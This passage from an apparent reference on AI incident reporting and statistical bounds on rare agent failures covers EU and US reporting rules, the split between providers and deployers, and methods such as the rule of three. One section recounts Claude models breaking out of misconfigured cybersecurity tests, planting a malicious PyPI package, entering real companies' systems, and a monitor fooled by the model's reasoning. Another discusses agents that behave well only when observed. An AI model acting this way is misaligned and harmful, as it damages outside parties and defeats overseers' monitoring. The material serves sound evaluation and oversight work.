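Article 55 of the EU AI Act separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). This rule has applied since August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce it since August 2026.

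Three US states have passed laws aimed at developers of the largest models. California's SB 53 came into force in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that it will cover developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028.

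Banks and other financial firms in the EU must also follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers failures of computer systems in general. For AI used in finance, A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that only incidents involving fundamental rights, such as discriminatory loan decisions, require a further report under the AI Act.

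| Rule | Who must act | What triggers a report | Deadline | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 72 | Provider of a high-risk system | Nothing; monitoring is continuous | – | Behaviour: performance data throughout the system's life, collected under a written plan |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer of a high-risk system | A risk or serious incident | At once for a serious incident, to the provider first | Some behaviour: monitoring according to the provider's instructions, and logs kept for at least six months |
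| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | A serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the most widespread harm | Behaviour in that incident, with an investigation |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a model with systemic risk | A serious incident | Without undue delay | Behaviour in that incident, plus model evaluations |
| California SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | A critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Mostly process: a published safety framework and summaries of risk assessments |
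| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developer | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | Mostly process: a published safety framework |
| DORA | Financial firm | A major computer incident | First notice within 4 hours of classifying it as major, and 24 hours of learning of it | Behaviour in that incident: its effects and cause |

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. California's law sets a higher threshold. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, deaths or injuries after a loss of control or a theft of the model, and certain cases of a model deceiving its developer. The 40 double payments would not count under either law.

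If the refund agent opened another customer's record, the shop might have to report it under EU data protection law, generally within 72 hours. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, a provider investigating an incident must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause.

Of these rules, Article 72 comes closest to requiring the kind of evidence this reference describes, but it sets no maximum error rate or minimum sample, so a provider could comply with a plan for monitoring that rarely detects problems. The reporting duties begin only when somebody notices an incident, so silent failures go unreported. Illinois's audits may add evidence of how models behave if the auditors examine the models' records as well as the developer's procedures.

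Monitoring plans can be rare where regulators encourage monitoring but don't require it. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance stresses continued evaluation, but Dolin and colleagues cite a review of AI healthcare tools registered with the agency in which only 9% had a plan for monitoring after deployment.

### Dividing responsibility

Under the AI Act, a provider develops a system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, includes both definitions. If the shop built its agent on a rented model, it would be both provider and deployer of the agent, while the model's developer would be the provider of the model.

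A company that turns an existing system into a high-risk one takes over the provider's duties. The original provider must then share technical documents, known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing, unless it clearly stated that customers must not make the system high-risk. Companies that supply models or tools for a high-risk system must agree in writing what information and access they will give. The Act exempts free and open-source tools from this requirement, but not general-purpose models.

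How the law divides duties doesn't determine who could have prevented a failure. Any of four companies might have prevented the PocketOS deletion: PocketOS by keeping the token off the computer, Cursor by blocking the command, Railway by delaying the deletion, and Anthropic by training the model to ask first. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway. Railway changed its own service but also pointed to the choice of token.

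Reid and colleagues distinguish systems by how far the deploying organisation's control extends. If one organisation runs every agent, it can stop them all. If several share a platform, each can stop only its own agents and depends on agreed rules for the rest. On the open internet, there may be nobody with the authority to stop the others. The refund agent falls between the first two cases, because the shop can switch it off but can't repair the model or the payment system.

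Before an incident, the shop should therefore have a contract with each supplier that provides a telephone number someone answers at night, a deadline for reporting faults, and a promise to preserve records on request. After 30 hours, Crane was still waiting to hear whether recovery was possible.

### When a test reaches real systems

Most monitoring duties are based on the assumption that a system can't harm outsiders until it has left testing. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own cybersecurity tests and found that Claude had also broken into real companies' systems. Anthropic first described these incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and revised that account in *Alignment assessment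 of cybersecurity incidents*, published in September.

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|
| 23 July | Begins reviewing 141,006 test runs and stops all cybersecurity tests |
| 24 July | Identifies three incidents |
| 27 July | Notifies the testing partner and contacts the companies affected |
| 30 July | Publishes its first account |
| August | Finds a fourth incident, from January, in runs that the first search had missed |
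| September | Publishes a new explanation after a wider search of about 481 million transcripts |

In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve hidden text. According to the prompt, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package within about an hour, and Claude used a password from one of them to enter a security company's database.

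Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about internet access, and neither knew the connection was open. Anthropic wrote that it would have helped to check every route to the internet beforehand and to watch the logs live. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours. The first two companies Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions, so only the search of old transcripts revealed them.

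In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the model, because Claude had written that it believed the targets were simulated. By September, Anthropic thought it had relied too much on those statements. Researchers reran the Mythos 5 case from various points, with clearer signs that the internet was real. Claude usually continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness, but maintains that isolating the tests properly would have prevented the incidents.

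When Anthropic ran one of its new monitors on the old transcripts, the monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because it, too, accepted Claude's written reasoning that the targets weren't real. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught such behaviour reliably. Anthropic already knew about all the incidents used in these trials, so the results may overstate how well the monitors would detect new ones.

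Anthropic added tests based on the incidents, including an exercise that cannot be solved without going beyond the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with about 30% for two newer models. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, is investigating the incidents with wide access to transcripts and staff.

Closing the internet connection wouldn't have prevented every such case. Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a separate test for which the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

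Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers such tests. Some argue that a research exemption puts them outside the Act, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, 2026). The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a system or model goes on the market, and Anthropic's tests fit that description. But the exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", and these tests reached real companies.

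Anthropic could reply that the Act defines such testing as taking place outside a laboratory or simulated environment, and that it had intended to run a simulation. That reply would be harder to make about a test that deliberately allowed internet access. Even if the exclusion applies, the Act requires companies to follow other EU law when they test. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month.

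## Estimating the risk of failures that have not been seen

An investigation usually starts with a known failure. But reviewers often find no failures, and the operator then has to work out how much to conclude from that.

Suppose a large retailer adopts the shop's refund agent and runs it 200,000 times a day. The retailer most fears a leak, in which the agent tells one customer another customer's address or payment details. Reviewers read 10,000 randomly chosen runs and find no leaks.

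### The rule of three

If a share *p* of runs contain a leak and the runs are independent, one run is clean with probability 1 − p, and *n* runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The retailer wants the highest leak rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when *p* is small. The retailer can therefore be 95% confident that the leak rate is below about 3/n.

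| Clean runs | Highest leak rate not ruled out | Leaks a day at 200,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 51,800 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 5,900 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 600 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 0.6 |

Reviewers would need 600,000 clean runs to lower the bound to one leak a day. At five minutes each, that would take 50,000 hours.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out the rule for doctors in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb through injury to a major blood vessel. The true rate could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 in one series and 12 in 100 in another.

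Very rare failures will probably not appear even in a huge sample. A failure that occurs once in 10 million runs has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million runs (1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%). But a system that handles 200,000 runs a day would fail this way about every 50 days.

The bound of 60 leaks a day is a worst case, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) warns that such bounds can lead to poor decisions. Suppose each leak costs £100 and an extra safeguard that stops them all costs £4,000 a day. The safeguard is worth buying if there are 60 leaks a day, but not if the true number is 20.

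To estimate the leak rate, the retailer can start with a prior, which describes how likely it considered each rate before the review. A prior that treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely gives an expected rate of 1/(n + 2), or 20 leaks a day. Jeffreys' prior, which Williams and colleagues used to smooth their counts, gives 0.5/(n + 1), or 10 a day. Both priors are meant to be neutral, but their estimates differ by a factor of two. The 2002 paper recommends using whatever is already known, such as the leak rate of an earlier version.

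A run of tests without failures is stronger evidence about common failures than about rare ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a formula for the difference. Suppose failure rates of 1% and 0.5% seem equally likely at first. After 520 tests without a failure, the probability that the higher rate is correct falls from 50% to 7%. If the two rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, it falls only to 44%, while a single failure in the 520 tests would raise it to 61%.

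### When reviewers miss failures

If reviewers notice only a share *s* of leaks, the probability that they notice a leak in a given run is s × p, so the bound becomes 3/(s × n). If they notice half of all leaks, the bound doubles to 0.06%, or 120 leaks a day.

The retailer can estimate *s* with planted leaks, but the estimate adds uncertainty. If the reviewers catch 14 of 20, as in the earlier example, their true catch rate could be as low as 46%. To be 95% confident overall, the retailer can allow a 2.5% chance of error in the catch rate and another 2.5% in the leak rate. Since ln 0.025 is about −3.7, the upper bound on the leak rate is 3.7 / (0.46 × 10,000), or 0.08%. That is up to 160 leaks a day, nearly three times the original figure.

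Real leaks may also be harder to spot than planted ones. *REal-time Assessment of Community Transmission (REACT) of SARS-CoV-2 virus* describes a similar problem in an English COVID-19 survey. Tests detected about 70% of infections in clinical settings, but the survey's planners assumed 65% because participants would swab themselves.

False alarms matter too, because the judge model from the earlier example would flag about 500 of 10,000 perfect runs, and people would have to examine those flags before calling the record clean. *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection*, which concerns surveys meant to show that an infection is absent or rare, accounts for both false alarms and missed cases.

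It may also take several examples to recognise a new kind of failure. If it takes ten, the bound rises from 3/n to about 16/n. Williams and colleagues assumed ten were needed in their audit of GPT-5.4. They also allowed for up to ten new kinds of failure, which raised their bound to about 20/n.

Human approval can also make a record misleading. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) considers a rule that lets an agent act alone after ten approvals in a row, with any rejection resetting the count to zero. The count then includes only actions that a person accepted. If the reviewer has been catching the agent's bad actions, the record is evidence of the reviewer's reliability rather than the agent's. The retailer should count every action the agent proposed, including those that staff rejected.

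### Assumptions that can break the bound

The sample has to be random, and the bound applies only to the population that was sampled. If reviewers read only web chats, the result doesn't cover phone calls. The bound can also be weak for small groups within the population. If 1% of requests concern furniture, a random sample of 10,000 requests includes about 100 of them, so up to 3% of furniture requests could still lead to leaks.

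The agent and its users must also stay the same. If the retailer changed the prompt after 7,000 of the reviewed runs, the new version has only 3,000 clean runs, which are consistent with as many as 200 leaks a day. Combining the two groups would assume the edit made no difference, which is part of what the review is meant to test. Users can change too, for example if a fraudster discovers a weakness and tells others.

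The retailer also has to choose the period before it sees the results. If leaks occur on average once in 1,000 runs, a record of 30,000 runs has about an 81% chance of containing 3,000 consecutive runs without a leak. Someone who picked out those runs and applied the rule of three would get an upper bound of 0.1% on the leak rate, but the confidence level would be much lower than 95%.

Correlated failures reduce the amount of information in a sample that contains groups of related cases. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, describes a standard correction for animals that live in herds. It divides the sample size by the design effect:

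D = 1 + (b − 1) × ρ

Here *b* is the number of cases from each group, and ρ measures how similar cases in the same group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If the reviewers read ten runs from each of 1,000 customers and ρ is 0.2, then D is 2.8. The 10,000 runs then provide about as much information as 3,600 independent ones, and the bound rises to about 170 leaks a day. The retailer can't estimate ρ from a record without failures, so it would have to take ρ from other data or assume a cautious value.

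Choosing runs individually at random avoids this problem for the period under review, but not for predictions about later periods. Suppose a database fault occasionally mixes up customer records for a whole day. If reviewers see no such fault in thirty days, they can rule out only a rate above about one day in ten, however many runs they read each day.

Two safeguards can also fail together more often when their failures are correlated. If each fails independently once in 100 runs, both fail together once in 10,000. But if both fail whenever the customer database is out of date, and at no other time, they fail together once in 100. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example to show that average rates for single steps are not enough to bound the risk of a whole sequence.

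Some harm appears only later, or in places the retailer's logs don't cover. A criminal might use a leaked address three months later, and the victim might complain to a bank. When a drug trial has no reported harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, how many patients they studied and for how long. If complaints take up to 90 days to arrive and only 4,000 of the reviewed runs are that old, only those 4,000 count towards a bound on harm revealed by complaints.

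### Repeated attempts

A low failure rate per run can still add up to a high total risk. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* calculates that, at a failure rate of 0.5% per action, 1,000 unattended actions have a 99.3% chance of at least one failure.

For tasks with several steps, the total risk also depends on what happens after the agent fails a step. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider tests that start an agent from prepared points in a dangerous task. Suppose the task has four steps and the agent fails all ten tries at each. If every later failure sends it back to the beginning, these results give 97.5% confidence that its chance of finishing the task within 169 tries at individual steps is at most 1%. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same results support that claim for only 10 tries.

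A fraudster who can resume a conversation where he left off is in the second position. The calculation also assumes that each step is no easier in real use than in the tests, which the tests can't establish.

### Looking where failures are more likely

Reviewing risky runs more often can give a much tighter bound if the retailer knows where leaks can occur. Suppose software can identify the 2% of runs, or 4,000 a day, in which the agent received another customer's details. A random sample of 10,000 runs includes about 200 of these. If reviewers find no leaks in those 200, the upper bound for this group is 60 leaks a day. If they instead read 5,000 runs from the group and find no leaks, the bound falls to 2.4 a day.

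An agent can't reveal details it never received, so that figure covers all leaks, but only if the software finds every run in which the agent received such details. Unless the retailer is sure that it does, it has to sample the other 98% as well. Even if it reviewed another 5,000 runs there and found no leaks, there could still be nearly 120 a day.

Skilled testers can also try to cause a leak. In an illustration by Kaur, an attack succeeds in 90% of attempts against an unsafe system and 10% against a safe one. One failed attack is as informative as about 4,400 prompts that cause no leak in a test meant to distinguish a leak rate of 0.1% from 0.05%. But attack results don't show how often ordinary customers would trigger a leak.

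Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, developed a method that does estimate a rate, for one request at a time. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful replies more common, sampled replies from this unsafe version, and corrected for the change:

estimated failure probability = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

where *k* is the number of replies, h(xᵢ) is 1 if reply *i* is harmful and 0 otherwise, and p(xᵢ) and q(xᵢ) are the probabilities that the normal and unsafe versions give to that reply. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely to write a certain harmful reply, that reply counts as one-thousandth of a failure.

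The team tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. Estimates from 1,000 altered samples mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary ones. A single test can miss most of the requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose the most probable next token, but with 10,000 random samples it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%.

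Small changes in a request's wording had large effects on the estimated risk. Phi-4's estimated chance of answering one request about spreading xenophobia was about one in a million, but for the most harmful of 25 rewordings it was 19%. An estimate for one request is therefore a poor guide to the rate across all customers.

The method requires access to the model's weights, so a retailer that rents its model can't use it. It also relies on a judge model to recognise harm, and the team tested only single replies from models that don't reason before answering. The 10,000 ordinary samples were too few to check the smallest estimates reliably.

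### Extrapolating from near-failures

A request can come close to causing a failure without doing so. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured how likely each test request was to produce a harmful output, then used the ten highest probabilities to predict the worst cases in a much larger set. They assumed the relationship

−log Q(n) = A × n^(−α)

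where Q(n) is the failure probability that only one request in *n* reaches or exceeds, and *A* and α come from fitting the curve to those ten results.

Suppose the worst 1 in 100 of the retailer's test requests each have at least a 1 in 100 million chance of causing a leak, and the worst 1 in 1,000 have at least a 1 in 10,000 chance. The number of zeros has halved, from eight to four. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase in requests, the worst 1 in 10,000 will have at least a 1 in 100 chance and the worst 1 in 100,000 at least a 1 in 10 chance, so the retailer would have a warning before it had seen any leaks.

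Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the results.

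Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, although a model could word the same instructions in many other ways. The method also assumes that test requests and real ones come from the same population, and with only ten results, chance can affect the fit. The team tested forecasts for sets up to about 1,000 times larger than the original, but predicting a year of the retailer's traffic from 1,000 requests would require a forecast for a set 73,000 times larger.

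OpenAI's replay forecasts have a better record for ordinary rates, but one was wrong by a factor of 21, and they don't cover the rarest failures. Williams and colleagues suggest that future replays could oversample risky conversations and correct for the oversampling. Checking any forecast of a one-in-10-million failure would still be slow, because it takes about 30 million runs to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

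### Behaviour under observation

All these methods assume that the agent behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. If a model detects tests and behaves well only during them, more tests barely help, because all the results depend on that one behavior. Suppose the retailer thinks there is a 1% chance that its agent does this. After 10,000 clean tests, the chance is still about 1%, since such an agent would have passed them all.

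Reviewing real runs reduces this problem if reviewers choose the runs after they end and the agent gets no sign of which ones they will pick. When a run needs staff approval, the agent may be able to tell that a person will look, so a clean record from those runs may not carry over to runs without approval.

Monitoring can support a bound on risk only for the activity it covers. In October 2026, outside reviewers found gaps in the coverage of a leading laboratory's monitoring of its own agents.

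### A statement of coverage

The retailer should publish its bound and the conditions under which it holds. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) recommends setting the acceptable failure rate publicly and in advance, as aviation does with its limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Statistics can't determine that rate, because it depends on a judgement about how much harm to accept. For high-risk uses, the paper also recommends documenting any kinds of input outside the certified scope.

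A statement for the refund agent could look like this:

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Versions | Agent release 12, with prompt 48 and the supplier's model dated 3 August 2026 |
| Period | 1–30 September 2026 |
| Population | All 6 million refund runs that began in web chat |
| Failure | The agent tells a customer another customer's address or payment details |
| Limit set in advance | 0.1% of runs |
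| Check | Reviewers read 10,000 runs, chosen individually at random after they ended, and found no leaks |
| Error rates | Reviewers caught 14 of 20 planted leaks, so their catch rate could be as low as 46%. They also flagged 3 runs that customer records showed to be clean |
| Bound | At most 0.08% of runs, or 160 a day, with 95% confidence if real leaks are no harder to spot than planted ones |
| Not examined | Phone requests, other kinds of failure, harm reported after 31 October, later versions, new methods of attack, and failures that arise between this agent and others |
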